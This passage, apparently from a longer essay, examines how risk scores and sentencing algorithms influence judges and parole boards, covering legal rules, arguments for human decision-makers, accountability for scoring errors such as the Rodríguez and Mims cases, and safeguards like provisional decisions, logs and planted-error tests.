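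China's Supreme People's Court adopted a looser rule in a December 2022 opinion. AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its results are for reference only, and judges remain responsible for their rulings. Judges may also stop using the tools at any time. But the opinion does not forbid courts from showing a judge a recommended sentence or warning her that her own is unusual.

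In England and Wales, official guidance makes judges personally responsible for what they issue in their own names. In February 2026, the second part of Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts recommended using AI to help reduce the backlog of cases, but not to replace human judgement (Szaniszlo, *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*). These recommendations do not bind judges. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, published in July 2026, includes AI in its summary of work to improve the criminal courts.

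### Would a judge who always follows the advice comply?

Suppose a judge decides to impose whatever sentence a program recommends, unless the law forbids it. She still reads the file, holds the hearing and signs the order. Some rules would make it harder than others for her to follow this policy.

| What the rule demands | Examples | Can she comply and still follow all the advice she receives? |
|---|---|---|
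| A human signs the decision | China's opinion | Yes |
| A human gives independent reasons | *Loomis* | In appearance |
| The defendant can contest the advice | Article 86, partly *Loomis* | Yes, if she hears his objections |
| Some advice is never given | France, Brazil, Kerala | Yes, but the banned advice should not reach her |

The easiest requirement for a judge to meet is that she sign the sentencing order. She is the person who passes sentence, and nobody can tell from the order whether she considered a different one. Recital 61 may set a higher standard, since a decision that a judge copies from a screen is hardly "human-driven", but it does not create a duty that a defendant could enforce.

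Finding reasons is not much harder. If the program recommends thirty months for Cole, the judge can point out that he broke into a home within about a year of his last conviction. If it recommends fourteen, she can mention his age, his guilty plea and the empty house. All of this is true and relevant, so either set of reasons could support a lawful sentence.

A Wisconsin judge who did this with COMPAS would be breaking the law, because the score would determine the sentence. But she would give sensible reasons for each sentence, and an appeal court usually sees one case at a time, so it would miss evidence that appears only across many cases. In Dane County, judges who had not seen the bail tool's recommendation still matched it about 70% of the time. If a judge had an independent 70% chance of agreeing in each case, her chance of matching twenty recommendations in a row would be less than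 one in a thousand (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). Such a run would be good evidence that she was following the tool, but a defendant appealing against his own sentence would rarely have access to the other nineteen cases.

The right to contest the advice can help Cole even before this judge. If he proves that last year's conviction belongs to someone else, the program will produce a new figure, and she will follow it. Access to the formula could help him in the same way if it exposed a bad weight. But she will not depart from the advice if he argues that the program has missed something, such as a threat that forced him into the burglary. The right to contest therefore protects him against missing facts only if the judge has effective authority as well as formal authority.

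A ban on reoffending scores does not depend on the judge's state of mind, because she cannot defer to a score she does not receive. She could still defer to advice the ban does not cover, such as a median sentence in France. A ban also denies the score to judges and parole boards who would use it well, for example to release people who are less likely to reoffend.

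## Why should a human keep the decision?

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that a person should make the final decision. A common defence is that judges do the job better, but that defence would fail if a program became as good as they are. *Justice by Algorithm*, a paper on the ethics of sentencing, compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy works out every sentence herself, while Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by a program that is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate one. If Joe's courtroom still lacks something, it must be something other than accuracy.

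The argument that judges have better information is about accuracy, so Joe could ignore it. The arguments about reasons, blame and legal change would still apply to him.

### Facts that no record holds

An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq (2020) retells her story in *A Right to a Human Decision* as the most powerful example for a view he rejects.

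Sentencing has more room for such mistakes. Only someone who listens to Cole will learn that a gang threatened his sister. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what people can count, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a right for people a generally sound rule may not fit. Whether a rule respects that right depends on how much it accounts for the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

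The standard objection to leaving the decision with a human is that judges also respond to irrelevant facts. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and Huq cites research in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate. Huq doubts that letting people appeal a machine's decision to a human would reduce mistakes, even if only people the machine had refused could appeal.

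Suppose a program refuses parole to 200 prisoners and is wrong about 30 of them. Half of the wrongly refused and half of the rightly refused appeal to a reviewer who gets 80% of cases right. She releases 12 of the 15 wrongly refused prisoners who appeal, but also 17 of the 85 rightly refused. The number of mistakes rises from 30 to 35 (30 − 12 + 17). To bring it below 30, she would have to be right more than 85% of the time, because the program was right about 85% of the people who appealed.

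The result depends on who appeals. If 25 of the wrongly refused prisoners appeal and only 50 of the others do, the same reviewer corrects 20 mistakes and makes 10 new ones. Huq expects who appeals to depend more on wealth and education than on the merits of the case. The count also gives equal weight to a needless refusal and a mistaken release, which many people would dispute.

Huq would rather improve the program for everyone than correct it one person at a time. If the data leave out something relevant, the developer should add it. Adding data works for facts that recur, such as whether a prisoner has a job waiting, but not for a threat that appears in one case out of thousands. Huq also points out that new facts cannot matter where the law lists the relevant ones in advance, as a speed limit does, but sentencing law is usually more open.

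The argument from information is therefore partly right, but it shows only that a human should listen to Cole. A clerk could do that, add "acted under threat" to the record and leave the sentence to the program.

### Reasons and answers

On one view of punishment, the state owes Cole a justification from someone who can tell him why he deserves thirty months and reconsider when he answers. A clerk who takes notes cannot do this. Courts also need reasons for their own work. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) explains that appeal courts look for errors in a judge's reasons, and that a failure to give any can itself be a ground of appeal.

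Chiao, however, thinks people overrate the transparency of human judges, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones (in Ryberg and Roberts's *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The federal judges who decided the mock war crimes appeal responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which few judges would give as a reason in writing. Volokh adds in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that judges often cannot tell why they believed a witness and find an explanation afterwards.

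Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand explanations from algorithms but not from judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (described in Young, 2022). A program is easier to test for racial bias than a judge, because researchers can give it the same case twice and change only the defendant's race, whereas a judge would probably remember the case.

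Chiao gives good grounds to doubt that a judge's reasons reveal what moved her, but reasons are useful even when they are insincere, because they commit the judge to claims that other people can check. If she says she chose thirty months because of the danger to the family at home, Cole can point out that the house was empty, whatever her real motive was.

A program could supply reasons of this kind too, and Volokh would expect AI judges to write more opinions than human judges do. It is harder to ensure that Cole's answer can affect the program's decision. If the program fixes the sentence first and writes the opinion afterwards, his objection will only produce a new opinion supporting the same thirty months. Volokh's design avoids this by comparing the best arguments for each possible result and choosing the most persuasive, so a good answer could change the sentence. Some human judges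 would be less responsive to a good answer than such a program. The argument from reasons therefore supports having a judge who can change course when someone shows that she is wrong, but it doesn't establish that the judge must be human.

Huq suggests that some people would find a machine less humiliating than a powerful stranger who airs their faults. He mentions an online therapy program that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. But part of the purpose of a sentencing hearing is to judge what someone did.

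### Blame and mercy

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from mere penalties, such as parking fines, because it expresses condemnation. *Justice by Algorithm* extends this idea to sentencing. The length of a sentence shows the offender how wrong the act was and shows the victim that the community takes the wrong seriously. This requires someone who is in a position to condemn the act and does so in public. When Joe passes a sentence near the maximum, he has formed no view of what the offender did, so the sentence doesn't express any attitude of his.

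The paper's remedy is "meaningful public control", which requires people with *standing* to keep moral responsibility for every sentence. Standing here means being entitled to act on behalf of the political community.

Mandatory sentences raise a difficulty for this argument. Where the law fixes life imprisonment for murder, the judge has even less choice than Joe, yet a life sentence plainly condemns the murderer. One answer is that the legislature condemned the murderer when it made the rule, but then it could also condemn people by adopting a sentencing program. However, legislators who fix the sentence for murder know what they are saying about murder, while nobody may ever have formed a view of the particular combination of facts that leads a random forest to recommend thirty months. The paper therefore accepts algorithms in sentencing but would limit how developers build them.

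The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also look for a reason that would still hold if machines became as accurate as judges. In work reviewed in the online law journal Jotwell, they propose that judgement should be "role-reversible", meaning that the person who judges could also be judged. Cole's judge will probably never face a burglary charge, but unlike a program, she is subject to the same law as Cole and has a life that a prison sentence could damage.

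Huq defines mercy as an official's choice to soften a consequence that someone lawfully faces. He argues that because nobody is entitled to mercy, the hope of receiving it cannot support a right to a human decision. This is correct about rights, but a prisoner with no right to a pardon could still reasonably object if the state abolished pardons. A legislature can leave courts room for mercy without giving anyone a claim to it.

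Volokh acknowledges the appeal of human judgement by describing a 1968 song by Yuliy Kim, written in honour of two lawyers who had defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The lawyer in the song reproaches the judges as fellow human beings who should be ashamed not to understand people like themselves. Reproaching a program that way would make no sense, but having human judges did not help the defendants.

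Volokh would accept merciful decisions from a machine that feels nothing. He thinks it should be enough if experts who didn't know the source found a program's rulings more compassionate than the judges'. His answer addresses the concern about what happens to defendants better than the concern about who has standing to blame or forgive them. People can also show mercy unevenly, as they did in Virginia.

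### Law that changes with its judges

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, contrast *equitable justice*, in which judges use moral discretion in each case, with *codified justice*, which favours standard rules. They expect AI to move courts towards codified justice, partly by changing what people value. Programs are cheap and at least look impartial, so people may come to see discretion as a defect. Legislators may then rewrite the law to suit the programs. They might, for example, replace a definition of murder that requires a "malignant heart" with one that a program can apply to recorded facts.

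Human judges change without anyone planning it, because they grow older, have experiences outside court and eventually retire, and their successors bring other views. A program may stay the same until someone updates it. If developers had trained a model on sentences from a time when courts treated violence within marriage as a private matter, it would have recommended similar sentences. Van Grunsven (2026) argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that one aim of modern law is to help people perceive moral matters better. She is mostly pessimistic about AI's effect on this, though she thinks it might also help.

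Jotwell's review of Re and Solow-Niederman compares the problem to video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal counts, but it only advises the referee on penalties and sendings-off, where players and fans expect a sense of fairness as well as a correct reading of the rules. The reviewer worries that even this advice could push referees towards the letter of the rules.

Huq replies that the power to correct the law does not have to belong to the judge in each case. A legislature could update a sentencing program for a whole country overnight, while judges' attitudes may take a generation to shift. But legislators seldom see the individual cases that reveal a bad rule. Judges' views can also change quickly, or for the worse. Re and Solow-Niederman's own example is the US Supreme Court, which seemed to change its outlook at once after the attacks of 11 September 2001,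 and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

This argument supports having human judges decide enough cases for courts to notice when a rule has stopped making sense. For example, judges might hear every appeal and a sample of ordinary cases, while the program would still set most sentences.

### Judging the judge by the output

Volokh thinks courts should ignore how a judge works and look at the results. He calls his test the John Henry test, after the railway worker in American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts then assesses the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge, since that is the judge it would replace.

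Volokh's test is whether a program's opinions convince the experts that its results are right; admiring the craft is not enough. If a program keeps convincing them, he asks, how can they still call it a bad judge? He would introduce it gradually, first having it draft opinions for a human judge. If she almost never needed to revise them, the court could let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking her work. In the United States, this change would generally need constitutional authorisation. Volokh also regards hacking as a serious practical danger.

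Ten cases would be far too few to test a program for a sentencing court. A program that makes a terrible mistake in one case in a hundred has about a 90% chance of getting through ten cases without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Human judges make terrible mistakes too, but if one program replaced them all, it could repeat the same mistake across the whole court system. The panel could also be too easy to persuade. A skilled writer could argue convincingly for giving Cole either fourteen months or thirty, so the experts should read the file and choose a sentence before they see any opinion.

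Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, stresses consistency. A fixed formula has no noise, because it always gives the same answer to the same facts, and the New York bail data suggest that it may also be less biased than judges. But a formula can be consistently biased, and some language models are not even consistent.

In *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) agrees that American courts are biased, especially against Black people, but expects AI to be just as biased. He adds that defendants could not challenge a company's secret program on appeal, and that its owners could quietly alter it. These are strong objections to buying a secret program, but weaker ones to using a program that the public can inspect and test.

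### A right to a tested machine

Huq tentatively concludes that people may be better off with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" than with a right to a human one. He uses "well-calibrated" broadly to mean that the program gives accurate percentages, does not rely on flawed training data, meets the ordinary standards of the industry, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

A human judge sentenced Eric Loomis, so a right to a human decision would have given him nothing new. Jeffrey Ewert's victory in Canada came closer to what Huq proposes.

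A right of this kind can also help people who never complain. If an audit finds that a tool overstates the risk from young burglars and the developer corrects it, every young burglar benefits, whereas an appeal by Cole might help only him.

Huq considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, so he does not want one to choose Cole's sentence. He does include predictions for bail and sentencing among their plausible uses. Cole could therefore ask for a well-tested tool to forecast his risk and a human to decide what he deserves. Huq's case against a right to a human decision is stronger for parole in a state such as California, where the decision depends mainly on risk.

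### Do people think a machine judge is fair?

Even an excellent machine judge could fail if people refused to accept its rulings. Simmons asks in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System* whether the public would regard predictive algorithms as legitimate. Volokh concedes that if the public did not see AI judges as legitimate, that might be reason enough to reject them, even if the public's view was irrational.

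In experiments, people tend to prefer human judges. Across two experiments with 1,822 participants in total, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, found that people trusted a human judge more than an algorithm, though they recognised that the algorithm would be cheaper and faster. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, and many sentencing hearings are emotionally complex.

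People judge fairness by the procedure as well as by who decides. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or its decision was easier to interpret. In some circumstances, people considered the AI proceeding no less fair than a human one. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that it could not understand the person's point of view.

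Barysė and Sarel's exploratory survey, *Algorithms in the court* (2024), is more relevant to judges who receive advice from an algorithm. People generally thought it fairer for a judge to use an algorithm to gather information than to analyse the information or select a decision. On that evidence, they might accept a program that finds similar burglary cases more readily than one that recommends a fourteen-month sentence.

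These findings don't show which procedure is fairer. Participants usually judge a short description, and they can't see whether the court would treat similar people alike or get the facts right. A real defendant often can't see this either. He might leave court satisfied because the judge listened to him, and never learn that another judge in the same courthouse would have given him half the sentence.

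The public can also place more trust in the worse method. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes and returned, under community pressure, to human choices, which found them far less often. Attitudes to new technology can change quickly, though. Volokh cites polls in which American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978.

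*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* proposes comparing human and machine judges by whether they can reach a legitimate sentence. It treats legitimacy as both empirical and normative. Roughly, a court has empirical legitimacy if people accept its authority, and normative legitimacy if they have good reason to accept it. Experiments on perceived fairness measure something close to empirical legitimacy. This matters because a court that nobody trusts will struggle to do its work, but a popular procedure can still be unjust.

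### When the machine only advises

The program only advises Judge Joe. No law makes him follow it, and he is free to overrule it. *Justice by Algorithm* therefore concludes that algorithms can undermine condemnation even in an advisory role. The argument from blame applies to advice whenever the judge stops forming her own view of the crime, but not when she sees a median of fourteen months, thinks about what Cole did and decides on eighteen.

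A judge who receives algorithmic advice can still hear about the threat to Cole's sister, so the argument from information is weaker against advice than against replacing the judge. It still has some force. Solove and Matsumi warn that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, and the judge may give the threat too little weight beside a precise-looking number. She can also still show mercy, although a rule that requires written reasons for every override makes this more work.

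Advice can make a judge's stated reasons incomplete. If the median influenced the judge without her noticing, her reasons will not mention it, and Cole cannot answer an influence that nobody has identified. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases the right to an explanation of opaque assistive AI on the value of being able to contest a decision. To contest this one, Cole would need to know at least what the judge saw on her screen.

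The argument from change applies almost as strongly to advising judges as to replacing them. If judges drift towards the usual sentence, their rulings show less of what they would have thought on their own. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* warns that courts which combine human judges with AI may become resistant to change.

Volokh's case for machine judges also starts with a program that advises judges, in this case by writing drafts for them. If judges almost never revise the drafts, he takes this as grounds for letting the program decide, but the judges may simply have stopped reading the drafts carefully.

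## Who is accountable, and when is the judge's control real?

A judge who has stopped checking the advice still signs the order, so the decision is formally hers. If the advice was wrong, the mistake may have started with someone she never met, and the person it harmed may have no one to hold accountable.

### One wrong tick in New York

New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. An opinion piece copied in the AI Incident Database attributes the denial to a high COMPAS score. According to *Code of Silence*, the official who completed his assessment had ticked "yes" on one question when the answer should have been "no".

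Rodríguez found the mistake, but COMPAS's maker kept the weights secret, so he could not easily prove that it mattered. After years in prison he knew men with similar backgrounds, and some of them showed him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19, which convinced Rodríguez that this answer was driving up his score. He returned to the board the next year with the faulty score still uncorrected, and this time the board released him.

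The official made the most obvious mistake, though errors are hard to avoid on a long form. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) count 137 inputs to COMPAS in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. If each has a one-in-200 chance of being wrong, about half of all assessments would contain at least one error (1 − 0.995¹³⁷ ≈ 50%), compared with about 4% for a form with nine inputs. They also cite people whose scores were wrong because of errors in their criminal records, and who could not correct those scores after the decision.

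The developer could have told Rodríguez what the wrong tick did to his score. Making a developer pay for a bad score is even harder, as a New Jersey bail case shows. In 2017 a state court released a man charged with illegally possessing a gun, and three days later he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that developed the Public Safety Assessment, arguing the tool was defective because it left out warning signs such as gun possession.

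In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed June Rodgers's claim. It held that the foundation's tool was information and guidance, which the law treats as speech and not as a product. It also found that the judge had "complete discretion" to reject the recommendation, which makes it hard to prove that the tool caused the release. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, agreed that the tool was not a product, partly because the foundation did not distribute it commercially. The court did not rule on causation. A company that sells its tool could not use the defence of non-commercial distribution, but it could still argue that a formula is only information.

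Judges in the United States are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, and parole board members generally have the same protection for release decisions. They must give reasons, which a higher court can review, but that review may be light. According to *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021), a California court can set aside a refusal of parole only if the record contains "no modicum" of evidence that the prisoner is currently dangerous.

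The agency that chose the tool has the most power to prevent the next mistake. It can pick a shorter form, insist on seeing how each answer is weighted, and have a second person check the answers. Canadian law requires the prison service to show that its tools work. Without such a requirement, an agency may answer only to legislators and voters, few of whom will hear about a wrong answer on a form.

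### Is anyone to blame?

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm that seems to be nobody's fault. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create such gaps. On his argument, a person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it. But the developer of a learning system cannot foresee everything it will do, the user cannot control how it works, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

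This argument barely applies to a checklist, since people chose each weight and ticked each box. It applies better to a random forest or a language model. But even then, an agency chose to use a tool whose errors it could not foresee, and we often blame people for choices of that kind. For example, we blame the owner of an unpredictable dog for a bite even if he didn't know whom it would bite.

In practice the bigger problem is that several people each hold a small share of the responsibility, and the law protects most of them. In the New Jersey case, the judge's freedom to reject the advice counted against holding the developer liable, and immunity protects the judge. The judge's discretion, which is supposed to keep a human accountable, helped leave a grieving mother with nobody to sue. She might have lost anyway, since neither court decided whether the tool was defective.

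Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite failure, in which blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human nearest the failure may absorb the blame and protect the technology, despite having little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but thinks the focus on them obscured the role of the people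 who had designed and run the plant that way.

A judge has far more authority than a shift operator and can legally ignore the advice, so she does not automatically fit this description. But she comes close if she has a few minutes per case, sees only the words "high risk", and cannot find out what produced them. If someone then asks why she kept a harmless man in prison, she is in roughly the same position as an operator reading the wrong tank.

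### A mistake that made the news

A year after New York's board refused Rodríguez, a similar error in a San Francisco bail case had the opposite effect. Lamonte Mims, nineteen, had served three months in jail after an arrest for breaking into cars, and was on probation when police arrested him again for having a gun, KPBS (2017) reported. The Public Safety Assessment form included a question about whether he had served an earlier sentence, and according to ABC7 News, the answer given was "no". The judge followed the tool's recommendation and released him under supervision. Five days later, police say, he and a woman shot dead a photographer, Edward French. Both pleaded not guilty.

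Within about a month, the organisation that had scored Mims admitted the error in a letter to the court and said a correct score would have kept him in custody. For *Letter offers window into mistaken release*, Lee (2017) obtained the letter and a transcript of the meeting where staff had presented the score. French's partner called the judge's decision "insane". A former police chief told KTVU that "somebody has to be held accountable for making that error."

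Rodríguez had to find the error in his case himself, and no former police chief demanded that anyone be held accountable for it. When someone commits a crime after release, there is a victim and usually a news story, but a man who is needlessly refused release stays in a cell, where he cannot prove that he would have behaved outside.

The judge in San Francisco probably had more control than Elish's operators. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer were also at the meeting, and anyone who knew about the three months in jail could have seen that the answer was wrong. But she could not have checked every form, and the court has struggled to find out how many are wrong. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) discusses an audit in which sheriff's staff reviewed 22 assessments and reported 98% accuracy. The court objected that the organisation carried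 out 8,134 assessments in 2025, so a sample of 22 left a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points.

The 98% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it presumably refers to individual answers rather than whole forms (no whole number of correct forms out of 22 comes to 98%). If 2% of answers are wrong and the errors fall at random, about one nine-question form in six contains a mistake (1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%), and one mistake was enough to release Mims. The San Francisco Superior Court has since announced that a public agency will take over the scoring, citing accountability as one reason.

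### The price of being wrong

Suppose a judge cared only about avoiding blame. Let *B* be the blame she expects if she releases someone who reoffends, and *b* the blame for holding someone who would not have. By the same reasoning that gave the cut-off for a risk score, she will hold a person with risk *p* if

p > b / (b + B).

If a judge gets nineteen times as much blame for a bad release as for a needless detention, she will hold anyone whose risk is above 5%. If a tool recommended release, she can share the blame. Suppose that lowers the ratio, *B*, from 19 to 4, which raises her cut-off to 20%. If the tool rated the person high risk and she released him anyway, *B* might rise to 39, which lowers the cut-off to 2.5%. A man with a 10% risk then goes free only if the tool recommended release, even though the recommendation gave the judge no new information about him.

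In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges in Kentucky who could already see each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. Staff calculated risk as before, but lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%.

Part of that rise came from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the new policy made them pay attention. But Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone had increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had none of the tool's risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they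 were low risk.

Albright considers this consistent with judges feeling safer once they could share the blame. It is good evidence that a recommendation does more than inform judges, but weaker evidence about their motives. They may instead have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. Comparing recommendations that the public can see with ones it can't would help distinguish these explanations.

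Review procedures can add to the imbalance. In California, the governor's office examines every grant of parole but only a small fraction of refusals, according to Bell and colleagues. A prisoner refused parole usually waits three to fifteen years for another hearing. Commissioners therefore know that the governor's office will check any grant for mistakes but is unlikely to check a refusal.

### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

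Because algorithmic advice can be faulty, many governments require a human to oversee it. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks these rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and finds that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight expected of them. By assuming that they can, the policies legitimize the use of tools with known faults and allow agencies and vendors to blame the human when something goes wrong. According to Hindi (2025), Green has also noted that overseers often have many cases and little time.

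This criticism applies to the *Loomis* ruling, which relied on judges to use COMPAS cautiously even though neither they nor Loomis could see the weights. The manual may also have described the formula wrongly. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the formula from Florida data and found that the scores did not seem to fall linearly with age, although the documentation indicated that they did. Only the company can confirm whether the documentation is wrong.

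Human review of an algorithm's advice may be better than none, even if it is unreliable. Louisiana's parole board, for example, released Alonzo Allen despite his risk score, but it has since lost the power to do so. Green agrees that removing the human is not the answer. He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before the public decides whether to approve the algorithm's use.

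How useful a human check is depends largely on the kind of error. A judge, like a defendant in Loomis's position, can spot a wrong entry on a form but not a wrong weight in the formula.

Green discusses a case in which the check worked. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave staff wrong risk scores for some reported families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding one could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, so they could notice when a score did not fit. Green's criticism is therefore strongest for errors inside the formula, which only testing by the agency or an outside researcher is likely to find.

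The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, has taken a step towards getting agencies to do that kind of work in advance. In March 2026 its task force on AI released a framework for agencies considering buying or using a tool. The Council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to police reports, public defenders' work and the classification of prisoners. An agency should consider, among other things, how much capacity for oversight it actually has. None of the three studies covers sentencing or parole, and agencies are free to ignore the framework because it is only guidance.

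### Ask the judge first

An agency that adopts a tool still has to choose when the judge sees the advice and in what form. The simplest safeguard is to require her to record a provisional decision before she sees the advice. Without that record, nobody else could tell how much the advice influenced her decision, and she might not know either.

In the laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people made their own forecast before seeing the algorithm's and seldom changed it afterwards. This suggests that people tend to keep their first answer, which protects the judge from bad advice but also makes good advice less useful. The participants were members of the public, and no one seems to have tested this design with judges passing sentence.

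### Ranges, doubts and blanks

A program could show Cole's judge that half of similar burglars got between nine and twenty months, and leave out the median. She would then have no single number to anchor on, though the ends of the range could also act as anchors. No experiment seems to have compared ranges shown with and without a median in sentencing.

Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, worries less about the number a judge starts from than about the subtler influence of "philosophy anchoring", in which a precise risk score leads her to favour one aim of punishment, keeping dangerous people locked up, over the others. Replacing a score of 40% with a range of "between 30% and 50%" would not help with this either. Donohue would rather show judges what their colleagues decided in other cases and why. Those reasons might help Cole's judge see that a short sentence was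 meant to keep a young man in work, which she could not learn from a percentile.

The little field evidence available does not clearly support telling judges how uncertain the advice is, though doing so seems obviously right. When Pennsylvania's parole board received reliability ratings, the less reliable predictions of violence seemed to matter more for violent offenders, but the small number of cases may explain this.

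When the program has too little data, it can leave the result blank, as the federal sentencing platform does for the smallest categories. Nobody appears to have tested how judges react to this. They may read something into the blank, as Virginia's judges probably did with an unticked box. The screen should therefore show that there were too few similar cases, so that the judge does not mistake the blank for a judgement on the offender.

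### Reasons and logs

If only departures need written reasons, a tired judge can save herself work by agreeing with the advice. A court could remove that incentive by asking for reasons either way. Cole's judge would have to explain why fourteen months suited this burglary, just as she would have to explain thirty. I found no court that requires this and no study of its effects. A likely weakness is that judges would soon reuse a stock paragraph whenever they agreed.

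A log could record the facts entered, the version of the program, the advice, the provisional decision and the final one. With such a log, Rodríguez could have proved which answer was wrong, and a researcher could have rerun his score. But a log that only counts overrides could do harm, because a supervisor might treat a high count as misconduct. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the overrides, which Angelova and colleagues could establish for bail judges only by studying what defendants did after release.

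Courts can also use such records to study the judges. Manchanda and colleagues suggest that models like the decision trees they fitted to the decisions of Houston's magistrates could show a judge the rules she follows, including any that seem to depend on race. She could then decide whether to keep them. Because this information is about her and not the defendant, it doesn't pressure her to decide the current case in a particular way.

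### Advice that arrives after the ruling

The *Recon Approach* goes further by keeping the program out of the first decision. Bell and colleagues designed it for California's parole hearings. The name refers to its two tasks, reconnaissance and reconsideration.

In reconnaissance, software extracts facts from the hearing transcripts so that researchers, legislators or journalists can study which facts tend to influence the board. In reconsideration, the software identifies individual decisions that depart from the board's usual pattern. Suppose the board grants parole to 90% of prisoners who have served more than 25 years, finished more than fifteen rehabilitation programmes and had no disciplinary report for five years. The software lists the 10% who were refused, and a person reads their files again. A refusal in California does not become final for 120 days, which leaves time to act on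 the list.

Laqueur and Copus proposed a similar review that selects decisions by their degree of error, but Bell and colleagues insist that reviewing individual decisions is unsafe without first studying the overall pattern. If the board refuses Black prisoners more often than others with the same record, those refusals look normal, so the software lists few of them and reviewers reverse few. If the software is then trained on those reversals, it will list even fewer next time. Someone who has already studied the overall pattern can correct for this, for example by having the software list each Black prisoner whose predicted result would change if he were not Black.

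The approach leaves the commissioner's control at the hearing almost untouched, since she has no advice to defer to. It also gives needless refusals the scrutiny that California now mostly reserves for grants. But the reviewers may defer to the list, assuming that a case missing from it is sound. Bell and colleagues described an early pilot, when the software for flagging cases was not yet fully developed. Hong later used the transcripts to measure how much the commissioner matters, but we can't tell from that whether reviewers given such a list would correct more injustices than they do now.

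### Can she catch a planted error?

A court can test whether its judges have effective authority, whichever design it chooses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions, so counting overrides will not show whether that authority is effective. A better test is to give judges files from closed cases with advice attached, some of it deliberately wrong, and see which advice they follow. Using closed cases ensures that the planted errors cannot affect a real sentence.

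The court has to count how often a judge rejects sound advice as well as how often she rejects bad advice. Suppose 20 of 100 files contain bad advice. One judge rejects the advice in 15 of those 20 files and in 8 of the 80 sound ones. Another rejects it in 15 of the 20 and in 60 of the 80. Both reject three-quarters of the bad advice, but the second judge rejects sound advice at the same rate, so she can't tell good advice from bad.

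The planted errors should include wrong entries and wrong weights. If judges catch only the wrong entries, the agency needs another way to find wrong weights.

Accidents have already provided something like a test of whether people notice faulty advice. Allegheny County's hotline staff did fairly well when the software failed, but the evidence from sentencing is less encouraging. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials miscalculated the sentence recommended by the guidelines. Actual sentences tended to be higher when the mistaken recommendation was too high and lower when it was too low. Some judges may well have spotted the mistakes, but too few to remove the effect.

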